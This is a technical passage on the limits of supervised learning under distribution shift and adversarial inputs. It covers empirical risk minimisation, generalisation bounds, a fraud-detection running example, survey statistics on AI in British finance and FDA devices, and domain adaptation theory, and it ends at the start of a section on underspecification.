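# The limits of supervised learning on novel and adversarial inputs

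## Supervised learning, novel inputs and adversarial inputs

Supervised learning fits a model to examples that are each labelled with the correct output. To build spam filters, malware scanners and many credit-scoring systems, people collect past cases, label each with the right answer, and run an algorithm that searches for a rule reproducing those answers. The finished model then produces answers for cases that nobody has labelled. Statistical theory gives good reason to trust the model on inputs that resemble the examples, but much less reason to trust it on novel or adversarial inputs. Novel inputs are of a kind that was absent or rare in the training data, and they arise without anyone intending harm. Adversarial inputs are chosen or altered by someone to make the model err. Whether another training method would do better depends on which properties of the supervised set-up cause failures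 on these inputs, and identifying those properties requires an exact statement of the set-up.

### Fitting a model to labelled examples

Suppose a card company wants to stop fraudulent payments. It has records of past payments and knows from later complaints and investigations which were fraudulent. Each payment has a record $x$ (amount, time, merchant, country, the customer's recent spending) and a label $y$, honest or fraudulent. A model $h$ is a rule that turns $x$ into a guess $h(x)$, and a loss function $\ell(h(x), y)$ assigns a number to that guess. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. In practice, different mistakes rarely cost the same. Seldin (2025), in the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a fire alarm in a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, where a false alarm costs 2,000 and a missed fire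 costs the house. A missed fraud and a wrongly blocked payment also differ in cost, but the 0-or-1 loss keeps the algebra short.

Given $n$ labelled payments and a set $H$ of candidate models, the company picks the model with the lowest average loss on the training examples:

$$\hat h = \arg\min_{h \in H} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(h(x_i), y_i)$$

This is empirical risk minimisation. With the 0-or-1 loss, the average in the formula is the training error. But the company cares about the true error, which is the expected loss $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}[\ell(h(x), y)]$ on payments from the distribution $D$ that generates them. Nobody can observe $D$, so the training error serves as a proxy. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey of security and privacy in machine learning, treats all supervised algorithms as versions of this procedure with different loss functions.

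### What a low training error guarantees

The link between the two errors rests on the i.i.d. assumption (for "independent and identically distributed"): training and deployment inputs are independent draws from one distribution. If it holds and $H$ is finite, then with probability at least $1-d$ over the draw of the training sample, every model in $H$ satisfies

$$\text{true error} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/d)}{2n}}$$

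Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, applies to a single model chosen before anyone looks at the data. It implies that the chance of the model's true error exceeding its training error by $\epsilon$ or more is at most $e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. The chance that this happens to at least one model in $H$ is at most $|H|e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$, the sum of the bounds for the individual models. Setting that sum equal to $d$ and solving for $\epsilon$ gives the square root.

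The term $\ln|H|$ accounts for choosing a classifier from the set $H$. Seldin compares the choice to picking an archer for a competition after each has taken one trial shot. With enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck. For the same reason, *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) warns that the single-model inequality is not automatically a guarantee when the same sample is used both to fit and to evaluate a classifier. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes $\ln|H|$ as the amount of information needed to specify which member of the set the training process selected.

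Suppose the card company has a million candidate models, 10,000 labelled payments and $d = 0.05$. Then $\ln|H|$ is about 13.8 and $\ln(1/d)$ about 3.0. Their sum divided by 20,000 is 0.00084, and the square root of that gives a margin of 0.029, or 2.9 percentage points. A single model fixed in advance would have a margin of 1.2 points, so choosing among a million adds only 1.7 points. A billion candidates would raise the margin to 3.4 points. Halving the 2.9-point margin would take four times as many labelled payments.

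Before the company draws its sample, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that none of the million models will have a true error more than 2.9 percentage points above its training error. If the chosen model errs on 1 per cent of the training payments, the company can then expect it to err on at most 3.9 per cent of future payments from the same distribution. The 95 per cent is the chance of drawing such a sample, not the chance that the model is right about any particular payment.

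The guarantee also applies only to average error, which can be low even when a model fails on every input of a rare kind. If one payment in 200 is fraudulent, a rule that approves everything has a true error of 0.5 per cent and catches no fraud. Papernot and colleagues argue more generally that a model can have high accuracy and still be far from the truth on inputs in low-probability regions. It can even score 100 per cent while being wrong throughout a region that has probability zero under $D$.

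The inequality is uninformative for very rich sets of models. Seldin gives the example of using a student's identity number to predict whether the student was born on an even or an odd day. There are $2n$ students, the sample covers at most half of them, and $H$ contains every possible assignment of answers. Some model in $H$ fits the sample perfectly, but its predictions for the other students are no better than guesses, so its expected true error is at least a quarter. The inequality still holds, but with a margin above 80 percentage points. Infinite sets need a different measure of richness, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which for linear rules is the number of features plus one. For 20 features and the same 10,000 payments, *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* gives a version of the bound that uses this dimension and has a margin of about 37 points.

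Engineers therefore seldom rely on such bounds for a large model. Instead, they measure the error on labelled examples held back from the fitting. If they use these examples to choose among a few candidate models, the finite bound applies again with $|H|$ equal to the number of candidates, and the margin is small. But the held-back payments come from the same records as the training payments, so a good score on them depends on the i.i.d. assumption as much as the formula does. Seldin says plainly that the results are not valid without that assumption.

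### How deployment data can differ from training data

Distribution shift is any difference between the training and deployment data distributions. The standard kinds differ in which part of the joint distribution of inputs and labels changes. Here, $p(x)$ is the distribution of inputs, $p(y)$ is the distribution of labels, $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of each label given the input, and $p(x \mid y)$ is the distribution of inputs given the label.

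| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | In the fraud case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $p(x)$ | $p(y \mid x)$ | The company opens in a new country, with unfamiliar merchants and amounts |
| Label shift | $p(y)$ | $p(x \mid y)$ | A data leak triples the share of stolen-card payments, which look as they always did |
| Concept shift | $p(y \mid x)$ | Possibly $p(x)$ | Tiny purchases at petrol stations, once honest, become the thieves' way of checking stolen cards |
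| Unseen class | The set of labels that occur | The classes already known | A model that sorts payments into "honest", "stolen card" and "hijacked account" meets payments that customers made themselves on a swindler's instructions |

These changes do different amounts of damage. Under covariate shift, the correct answer for each input stays the same, so a model that had learned the true rule for all inputs would lose nothing. But training checked the model only on inputs like those in its training data. Under concept shift, the old labels have become wrong, so even a model that learned them perfectly will make errors. An unseen class is worse still, because none of the available outputs is correct. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a classifier of cats and dogs, which cannot classify a fish as a fish if its training included no fish. It will still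 return "cat" or "dog" because, as Papernot and colleagues note, classifiers always output a class, even when the input lies outside the expected distribution.

Actual changes mix these kinds, and the choice of labels can make one kind look like another. If the card company uses only the labels "honest" and "fraudulent", a new swindle belongs to a known class, "fraudulent", but lies in a new region of $x$ about which the training data contained no information. Even a shift that looks small to a person can change accuracy dramatically. Seldin mentions a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then applied to Twitter, both of which are in English and easy for people to read.

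The i.i.d. bound alone gives no guarantee under distribution shift. Some guarantees do hold under some shifts, but they require further assumptions about how the training and test distributions relate. *Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024) therefore argues that calling a model robust means little without specifying which input changes the model must withstand and how much performance loss the user will tolerate.

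### Inputs that an opponent chooses

A fraudster whose payment is declined can try a smaller amount, another merchant or a different hour. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the term evasion attack for altering inputs to a deployed model so that its predictions change to suit the attacker. Corrupting the training data is instead called a poisoning attack. Measuring how well a model resists evasion requires a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker can change, what they know and what they can query. The fraudster, for example, can change the amount and the time but not the cardholder's spending history. An attacker who knows the model's internal parameters can carry out a white-box attack, while one who can only submit inputs and see the outputs is limited to a black-box attack.

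Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the part of the threat model that says what may change into a set $S$ of allowed changes and wrote the resulting risk next to the ordinary one. For a model with parameters $\theta$ and loss $L$:

$$\text{ordinary risk} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

$$\text{robust risk} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

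The second line takes the greatest loss that any allowed change $\delta$ can produce on an input with its true label, then averages that loss over random draws of labeled inputs. The label stays fixed when the input changes, so $S$ should contain only changes that leave the right answer the same. For photographs, Mądry and colleagues allowed a small change to every pixel, up to a fixed limit. For payments, $S$ would contain changes to the fields that a thief controls.

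Robust accuracy is the share of inputs still classified correctly after the worst change the threat model allows. With the 0-or-1 loss, it equals one minus the robust risk. Suppose the fraud model classifies 980 of 1,000 payments correctly, but for 300 of those 980 some allowed change would flip its answer. Its ordinary accuracy is 98 per cent and its robust accuracy is 68 per cent. A normal test would measure only the ordinary accuracy. Robust accuracy is somewhat pessimistic as a forecast of losses, since honest customers do not alter their purchases to cause a misclassification, so a company might prefer to compute it over fraudulent payments alone.

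Formally, most attacks are a kind of distribution shift, as Papernot and colleagues point out, because the attacker changes the distribution of inputs that the model receives. Unlike the shifts in the table, such as payments from a new country, this shift depends on the model, because the attacker looks for inputs that the model gets wrong. An error region that ordinary payments enter once in a million times hardly affects the true error, but an attacker who finds it can send every payment there. Empirical risk minimisation does nothing to prevent this, and Mądry and colleagues observe that it often fails to yield robust models. There are several competing explanations for why the vulnerable regions lie so close to ordinary inputs.

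### Four properties of the supervised set-up

The set-up has four properties that could account for these failures.

In supervised learning, people set the list of possible outputs and the right answer for each example before training begins. A class that appears later is not on the list, so the model cannot output it. An answer that has since changed stays in the data as an error.

Supervised learning uses a fixed sample from limited sources. A card company's records, for example, cover only its own customers in certain years. The training error doesn't reflect cases missing from the records, and a larger sample from the same sources reduces sampling error without adding those cases.

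Supervised learning minimises an average loss. One odd payment among 10,000 has a weight of one ten-thousandth in that average, so an error on it barely raises the loss. The error may be expensive later, when an opponent exploits it repeatedly.

Finally, the model's parameters are fixed at release, while customers and thieves continue to change their habits. An attacker who can query the model can try many inputs without it changing between attempts. Some systems do update as new data arrive, but attackers can then influence them through the inputs they submit.

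### Self-supervised learning and reinforcement learning

Self-supervised learning is training on targets made from the data itself, such as a hidden word or image patch. To train a language model, a program takes a sentence from a large collection of text, hides one word, and has the model assign a probability to every word in its vocabulary. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the hidden word. This is about 1.6 if the probability was 0.2, and near zero if it was close to 1. The card company could do the same with payment histories by hiding one payment and training a model to predict it from the others. No one has to label anything, so the sample can be far larger and more varied. But training still minimises an average loss on a fixed sample, so the formula for empirical risk minimisation still applies, with the hidden word in place of $y$.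 Developers also commonly freeze the trained model before release. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a pretrained model on a narrower task or data set, often brings human labels back in.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial, using rewards for outcomes instead of correct answers. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions from what it observes. Papernot and colleagues give the example of an intrusion detector that may shut down part of a network and is rewarded according to indicators of the system's state, such as processor load and free memory. Training adjusts the policy $\pi$ to increase the expected total reward, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_1 + r_2 + \dots]$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The main difference from supervised learning is that the policy's own actions help determine which situations arise, so the agent can gather data that no one collected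 beforehand. What it can encounter still depends on the environment that its developers provide for training. As in supervised learning, the objective is an average, here of rewards, and the policy can be frozen at release. Systems that act can also be trained by supervised learning. Behaviour cloning, for example, trains a model to copy an expert's recorded actions, such as a fraud analyst's decisions, and it keeps all four properties.

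## Why most deployed decision systems are trained on labelled examples

A company could try any of these methods to automate a decision, but practitioners have long assumed that it will almost always choose supervised learning. In a 2022 online course, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the research group Google Brain, credited supervised learning with about 99 per cent of the economic value that machine learning was creating. He based this figure on his own judgement rather than a calculation, and gave it a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Counts of AI systems in finance and medicine offer a more current but indirect test.

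### AI systems in British finance

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports on a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority of the British financial firms they regulate. Among the 118 firms that replied, gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, made up 32 per cent of reported AI use cases. Transformer-based models, the family that includes today's language models, came second with 10 per cent, closely followed by other kinds of decision tree. The rest included linear models, older neural networks and clustering. In answer to a separate question, firms said that 17 per cent of use cases involved foundation models (large models pretrained on broad data for many uses). Automation with "dynamic models", presumably models that go on changing in use, accounted for 2 per cent.

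These categories describe the type of model, so the training method has to be inferred. Gradient boosting needs a correct answer for each training example, so nearly all of that 32 per cent must be supervised. Most of the other tree-based and linear models probably are too. Clustering is not, since it groups cases without labels, and foundation models are trained mostly by self-supervision. The supervised share in 2024 therefore lay somewhere between a third and five-sixths of use cases, and was probably above half.

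Counting use cases also ignores how important each one is. A fraud model that scores every payment at a large bank counts the same as an assistant that helps twenty people draft job advertisements. The Bank of England partly corrected for this by asking firms to rate the materiality of each use case, meaning its impact on customers, finances or business decisions. Firms rated 16 per cent of all use cases as high-materiality, but only 12 per cent of those that used foundation models. Foundation models therefore made up about 13 per cent of the high-materiality cases, a little below their 17 per cent share of the total. Also, 45 per cent of all use cases involved no automated decision-making, so nearly half of the count has little to do with decision systems.

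The mix of reported AI systems had changed by the fourth survey, which the Bank and the FCA published on 26 October 2026. Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, accounted for 56 per cent of them, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary. At most 44 per cent, then, were conventional supervised models. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) warns that comparisons with 2024 need care, because both the respondents and the scope of the questions changed. The survey received replies from 196 firms, but most of the detailed findings come from 105 fuller responses. Ten firms supplied 43 per cent of the reported systems, so a few large banks could have greatly affected the average.

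Even with those cautions, we can no longer safely say that most AI systems in British finance learned from labelled examples. The claim is more plausible for systems that make decisions about customers. Lewis Silkin also reports that 80 per cent of respondents had deployed AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps), but most of these agents only recommended actions to a person. Fewer than 10 per cent of respondents used agents, or planned to use them, to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments. The rest leave such decisions to people, hand-written rules and older kinds of model.

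### AI-enabled medical devices in the United States

The FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, keeps a public list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised for sale. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, counted 1,614 entries in the update of 4 September 2026, and Mesko (2026) also gives a figure of over 1,600 in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. The true number is probably higher, because the FDA finds devices by searching authorisation documents for AI terms and warns that the list is not comprehensive.

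The FDA's radiology panel reviewed 76.5 per cent of 1,430 AI medical device authorisations up to December 2025, according to a study that GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026) summarises. Pathology had nine and psychiatry had none. Authorisations rose from an average of 1.8 a year between 1995 and 2014 to 264 a year between 2023 and 2025.

Reading a scan is a standard example of supervised learning, with the image as $x$ and the diagnosis as $y$, so the dominance of radiology suggests that most of these devices use supervised learning. But the public documents rarely show whether they do. Of the documents for 1,016 devices on an earlier version of the list, 15.6 per cent contained no detail about the AI, and another 28.6 per cent contained only basic AI terms. Even the common description "convolutional neural network" doesn't show that a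 device was trained on labelled examples, because developers can train that architecture with or without labels.

*How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (Singh et al., 2025) sorts 1,016 authorisations by clinical purpose, type of data and what the AI does with the data. Image analysis was the most common use, and a growing group of devices generated data, for example by sharpening scans. These categories would group a sharpening model trained on pairs of blurred and clean scans (supervised learning) with one trained on blurred scans alone with parts hidden (self-supervised learning).

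The list also counts authorised programs whether or not anyone uses them, so a program that thousands of hospitals run every day counts the same as one that nobody bought. Like the financial count, the medical count supports the claim that most systems that classify cases are supervised, but it doesn't show what share of decisions or money supervised systems account for.

### Labels from past records

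The simplest reason is that many organisations have labelled data before they consider machine learning. A lender knows which past borrowers repaid, and hospitals store scans with radiologists' reports. Golshani, the radiologist who led the study that GigHz describes, attributes his field's lead partly to its digital images, common file standards and existing systems for sending scans to the person who reads them. His study did not test that explanation, but the explanation fits the contrast he draws with internal medicine, where the relevant facts may be spread over notes, laboratory results and earlier visits.

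Records of this kind have a gap that matters later. A lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, so its labelled examples come from the distribution of approved applicants,

$$p(x, y \mid \text{approved}),$$

while the model will score everyone who applies. Suppose the lender has always rejected people without a fixed address. Its records then contain no evidence on whether they repay. The gap comes from the fixed sample, and it exists before any customer or opponent changes their behaviour.

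### Measuring error before release

Developers can test any number of models on labelled examples held back from training before using any of them on real cases, because the labels stay the same whatever a model predicts. If 10,000 held-back payments include 50 frauds, a card company can run an old model and a new one on all 10,000 in an afternoon and count how many of the 50 each catches.

This is much harder when the system chooses actions that affect what happens next. Hospital records show how a patient did on the treatment that the doctor chose, and nothing about how the same patient would have done on another. One standard remedy is to reweight the recorded cases. If past doctors chose action $a_i$ for patient $x_i$ with probability $\mu(a_i \mid x_i)$, and the outcome was $r_i$, then an estimate of the average outcome under a new policy $\pi$ is

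$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i \mid x_i)}\, r_i .$$

Suppose doctors gave a drug to one in 50 patients of a certain kind, and the new policy always gives it. Each treated patient then has a weight of 50 and each untreated patient a weight of zero, so a few lucky or unlucky cases can decide the result. If doctors never gave the drug to such patients, the records contain no treated cases to reweight. The formula also requires the analyst to know $\mu$ and $x_i$ to include everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome, which hospital records seldom guarantee.

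In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 88 per cent of firms using AI said they monitored simpler measures such as accuracy, precision, recall or similar quantities. In fraud detection, precision is the share of a model's alarms that are right, and recall is the share of true frauds that it catches. Fewer firms, 72 per cent, monitored robustness and stability.

Because accuracy is easy to measure, it can also crowd out harder tests. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) linked only 34 of those devices to registered prospective trials, in which researchers plan the study before they collect the data. Three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* reports that industry led 32 of the 34 trials and that the trials' designs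 focused heavily on accuracy. A device can agree with expert readers on nearly every stored scan and still leave patients no healthier, for instance if doctors would have found the same tumours without it.

### The cost of trial and error

Reinforcement learning would let a lender fill the gap in its records, because the system could approve some doubtful applicants and see what happened. Suppose the lender grants loans of £5,000 to 1,000 randomly chosen applicants whom it would normally reject. If a quarter default and each default costs £3,000 after recoveries, it loses £750,000. If each of the other 750 pays £600 in interest, it earns £450,000. The experiment costs £300,000 and yields 1,000 labels. A lender might well pay that once, but it would have to keep paying for a system that learned mainly by trial. The calculation also leaves out the harm to the 250 borrowers who defaulted.

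In medicine, the objection to learning by trial and error is ethical and legal as well as financial. Researchers can assign treatments at random, but only in trials with ethical review, usually with patients' consent, and only when they do not already know which treatment is better. No hospital would let a system learn to read scans by missing tumours. Developers can avoid these problems by using a simulator, but simulators work better for board games and warehouse robots than for human illness. They can also train on records of past decisions, but that brings back the reweighting problem.

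This reason and the previous one matter most where errors have serious consequences and feedback is slow, as in lending and medicine. They barely apply where a bad choice does almost no harm, and trial-and-error learning has spread furthest in those areas.

### Approval of a fixed product

Most AI medical devices reach the American market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The evidence covers a particular version of the software, so if the software retrained itself every night, the version in use would no longer be the one the FDA had reviewed. The FDA lets makers agree certain updates in advance, but they must still specify what will change and how they will test it.

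In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's discussion paper treats varying outputs and possible continuous adjustment after deployment as potential sources of new risk. The paper sets no policy, but it shows that the FDA considers a changing model the difficult case.

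Banks face a similar preference internally, since separate teams usually validate a model before the business may use it. According to the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several participants at the Bank's meetings with firms in late 2025 said that the usual approach to validation could not continue in its current form as generative and agentic systems spread. Validators traditionally try to understand how inputs lead to outputs, which participants said was no longer workable for very complex models. Participants suggested testing and monitoring the outcomes of the whole system instead.

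Strictly, this is a reason to freeze a model's parameters, not to train it on labelled examples, since a developer could equally submit a frozen policy trained by reinforcement learning.

### Boosted trees on tables

Much of the data behind decisions on credit, fraud and insurance comes as tables, with a row for each case and a column for each fact, and boosted trees do very well on them. The method starts from a constant guess and improves it by repeatedly fitting a small decision tree to the remaining errors:

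$$F_m(x) = F_{m-1}(x) + \eta\, t_m(x)$$

Here $F_m$ is the model after $m$ trees, $t_m$ is the newest tree and $\eta$ is a step size that limits how much any one tree can change the prediction.

If 10 per cent of a lender's borrowers default and the loss is squared error, the first prediction is 0.10 for everyone. One fifth of borrowers missed a payment last year, and 30 per cent of them default, against 5 per cent of the rest. When the first tree splits borrowers on missed payments, the average errors in the two groups are +0.20 and −0.05. With a learning rate of $\eta = 0.1$, the predictions move to 0.12 and 0.095. The second tree is fitted to the remaining errors and might split on income. After several hundred trees, the model can represent quite complex combinations of facts.

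Decision trees suit tables because each split depends only on the order of the values in a column, so it makes no difference whether income is in pounds or pence. Useless columns also do little harm, and training often takes minutes on an ordinary computer. The columns have names, which makes it easier to report what influenced a decision. In the 2024 survey, 72 per cent of the firms using AI told the Bank of England that they ranked features by importance, and 64 per cent used Shapley values, which divide a single prediction among the input features.

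Pretrained models have recently challenged this position. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann et al., 2025) introduced TabPFN, a transformer trained on millions of artificial tables. Given a company's labelled rows and a new row, TabPFN predicts the missing label without any further fitting. On data sets of up to 10,000 rows, it took only seconds to beat methods that had been tuned for hours. *TabArena* (Erickson et al., 2025) compared a wide range of methods on 51 data sets. Boosted trees remained strong, neural networks caught up when they had more computing time and several versions were combined, and pretrained models did best on the smaller data sets.

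A lender that switched from boosted trees to TabPFN would still rely on supervised learning. Hollmann and colleagues trained TabPFN to predict known answers in artificial tables, and it also needs labelled examples from the lender. If those examples leave out everyone the lender rejected, TabPFN has no more evidence about those people than boosted trees have.

### Assistants, agents and recommenders

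Language models weaken the claim more seriously, because a company can now automate a classification without collecting its own training labels. A bank can sort complaints by urgency by giving a language model each complaint along with a paragraph describing the categories. The model learned mostly by predicting text, and its developer then trained it further with a mix of human examples and rewards. But someone still has to label a few hundred complaints by hand if the bank wants to know how often the answers are right. The bank then uses labels for testing instead of training, and the test still covers only complaints like those in the sample.

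In medicine, this change is hard to see from the counts. In a 2025 version of its list, the FDA said it would look for ways to tag devices that use foundation models, from language models to systems that combine text and images. It encouraged makers to mention such functions in their public summaries.

Recommenders are a different kind of exception, and neither the British surveys nor the American list covers the websites that use them most. Many are supervised models that predict whether a user will click, with past clicks as labels. But a recommender that shows only the items it currently rates highest gets no data on the rest, just as a lender gets none on rejected applicants. In *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, Li and colleagues (2010) addressed this problem at Yahoo by adding a bonus for uncertainty to each article's predicted click rate. An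 article with few past showings gets a large bonus, so the system shows it, and the bonus shrinks as evidence accumulates. On records of more than 33 million visits, the method got 12.5 per cent more clicks than a similar one that ignored differences between readers.

Those records came from visitors to whom Yahoo had shown articles at random, an experiment that lost it a few clicks. Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, later applied reinforcement learning to recommendations at YouTube, where the system chose from millions of videos. They trained the policy on logs of what earlier systems had shown and used weights like those in the formula above to correct for those systems' choices. Systems like these change two of the four properties, since their choices help determine the sample and their parameters are updated frequently rather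 than staying fixed.

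## Why accuracy on labelled data does not carry over to novel inputs

A card company can measure its fraud model's error on payments like those in its records, but that measurement puts no limit on the error for payments of a new kind. Suppose the model errs on 1 per cent of familiar payments, and a share $q$ of future payments is novel. In the worst case the model gets every novel payment wrong, so its overall error is

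$$(1-q)\times 0.01 \;+\; q\times 1$$

The overall error rate is about 3 per cent if 2 per cent of payments are novel, and about 21 per cent if 20 per cent are novel. In the second case, cutting the error rate on familiar payments tenfold would only lower the overall rate to about 20 per cent.

The actual error rate may be much lower than the worst case. If 20 per cent of payments were novel, a model that erred on 10 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the rest would have an overall error rate of 2.8 per cent. The actual rate depends on how the new payments relate to the old ones, and any guarantee has to assume something about that relation.

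### A bound on the error after a shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out one set of sufficient assumptions. They call the distribution that supplies the labelled examples the source, $S$, and the distribution on which the model will work the target, $T$. Leaving aside sampling error, every model $h$ in the set of candidates $H$ satisfies

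$$\epsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \epsilon_S(h) \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) \;+\; \lambda$$

The source error $\epsilon_S(h)$ is the ordinary true error on familiar inputs, which a company can estimate from held-back examples.

The divergence $d_{H\Delta H}$ measures how differently the candidate models behave on the two distributions. Half of it equals the largest change in the rate at which any two models in $H$ disagree:

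$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) = \max_{h,h' \in H}\Big|\Pr_S[h(x)\neq h'(x)] - \Pr_T[h(x)\neq h'(x)]\Big|$$

If two fraud models disagree on 3 per cent of payments at home and 15 per cent abroad, this term is at least 12 percentage points. When two models give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong. The company had little reason, based on the home data, to prefer either model, but the choice matters far more abroad.

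The joint error $\lambda$ is the lowest total error, source plus target, that any single model in $H$ can achieve. Ben-David and colleagues give the example of a spam filter trained on current users' email and then adapted for a new user. If the new user wants the newsletters that everyone else marked as spam, no single filter can suit both the new user and the current ones. The joint error is large even if the new user receives the same mix of email, so that the divergence is zero.

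To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the model that achieves the joint error. On the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree, so $\epsilon_T(h)$ is at most $\epsilon_T(h^*)$ plus their rate of disagreement on $T$. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on $S$ by at most half the divergence. On $S$, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at most $\epsilon_S(h) + \epsilon_S(h^*)$ of the time. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, because the two errors of $h^*$ sum to $\lambda$. With a source error of 1 per cent, a divergence term of 12 points and a joint error of 2 per cent, the fraud model would err on at most 15 per cent of foreign payments.

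In practice the company would struggle to estimate those numbers. It can estimate the divergence without foreign labels, by training a classifier to tell home payments from foreign ones, but a finite sample adds another term to the bound. For linear rules on 20 features and 95 per cent confidence, that term is about 82 percentage points with 10,000 unlabelled payments from each country, and still about 10 points with a million from each. The joint error is harder to estimate because that does require foreign labels. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes it as a nonestimable term that reflects how hard the adaptation problem was to begin with.

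Many adaptation methods try to shrink the divergence by learning features that make source and target look alike. This can raise the joint error, for instance if the method discards details needed to recognise fraud abroad. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites evidence of this for the well-known Domain Adversarial Neural Network. The lowest achievable joint error was much higher on its features than on those of an ordinary pretrained network.

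### Reweighting and missing examples

A more direct repair is to reweight the training examples, as analysts do with hospital records, so that their mix matches the target. Each example gets the weight

$$w(x,y) = \frac{p_{\text{target}}(x,y)}{p_{\text{source}}(x,y)}$$

If large payments make up 5 per cent of the company's records but 20 per cent of payments in the new country, each large payment gets a weight of 4 and every other payment a weight of 0.84. The weighted average loss then estimates the loss in the new country, provided that payments of each size are otherwise alike in the two countries.

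But no weight can help if the records contain no large payments. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proves that the reweighted loss equals the true target loss when the training distribution covers every input and label that can occur in the target. Otherwise, the reweighted loss leaves out the loss on everything outside that coverage, so it is too low for losses that are always positive. The lender with no data on rejected applicants has this problem, and so does the card company if a fifth of its future payments are of an unrecorded kind.

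Fang and colleagues illustrate this with red and blue dots in a grid of four squares. The training data covered only the two left-hand squares, while the test covered all four. Under one arrangement of the colours, reweighting did well because the learned boundary happened to suit the right-hand squares. Under another, it failed completely. Their own method succeeded in both cases, but it had one labelled example from each square and trained directly on those from the two right-hand squares.

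Where coverage is merely thin, a few heavily weighted examples dominate, as with the rarely prescribed drug, and *Mandoline* (2021) notes that this reduces the effective sample size. A common measure of that size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If only 10 of the company's 10,000 payments resemble those in the new country, and those 10 carry almost all the weight, the effective sample size is about 10. The reweighted estimate is still correct on average, but far too noisy to act on.

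### What the impossibility theorems assume

Studying unlabelled payments from the new country does not guarantee that an algorithm will avoid these problems. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) considered algorithms that receive labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs. They proved that no such algorithm is guaranteed to succeed under covariate shift, where each input has the same correct answer in both places, if only the divergence or only the joint error is small. A small divergence and a small joint error together are sufficient, even without covariate shift.

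One construction puts inputs at evenly spaced points on a line. The source distribution uses only the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target distribution uses only the even-numbered ones. For models that draw a single cut-off along the line, the divergence between the two distributions is tiny because no cut-off separates them well. The covariate shift assumption, that a point has the same label in both distributions, holds trivially because no point occurs in both. The even points could all have label 0 or all have label 1. The algorithm receives the same data in either case, so any answer that is right in one case is wrong in the other. Its two error rates therefore sum to 100 per cent, and in at least one case it errs half the time or more.

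The same authors show that reweighting can increase the error. In one of their examples, the target inputs all lie in a narrow strip, and reweighting cuts the error from 100 per cent to zero. When the target labels are flipped, reweighting instead raises the error from zero to 100 per cent. Nothing in the labelled source data or the unlabelled target inputs distinguishes the two cases.

These are worst-case results about a learner that knows nothing else. Real payments are rarely so irregular, since a payment of £20.01 is usually honest if one of £20.00 is, and the researchers who proved these results write that domain adaptation clearly works in practice. But a learner needs quite strong extra knowledge to do better. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) shows that even under very strong assumptions about source and target, the number of examples required can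 grow without limit.

The theorems also assume that the learner has no labels from the target. With a few labelled even points, the learner could tell the two worlds apart. In their earlier paper on the bound, Ben-David and his co-authors therefore also analysed training to minimise a weighted mixture of source and target error, and showed how to choose the weights from the divergence and the sizes of the two samples. Of the four properties of the supervised set-up, these results depend on the fixed sample.

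### Models with equal test scores and different behaviour

The bound allows for models that agree on familiar inputs and disagree on new ones, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces them. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested whether it does. Underspecification means that many models fit the training data equally well but behave differently on other inputs.

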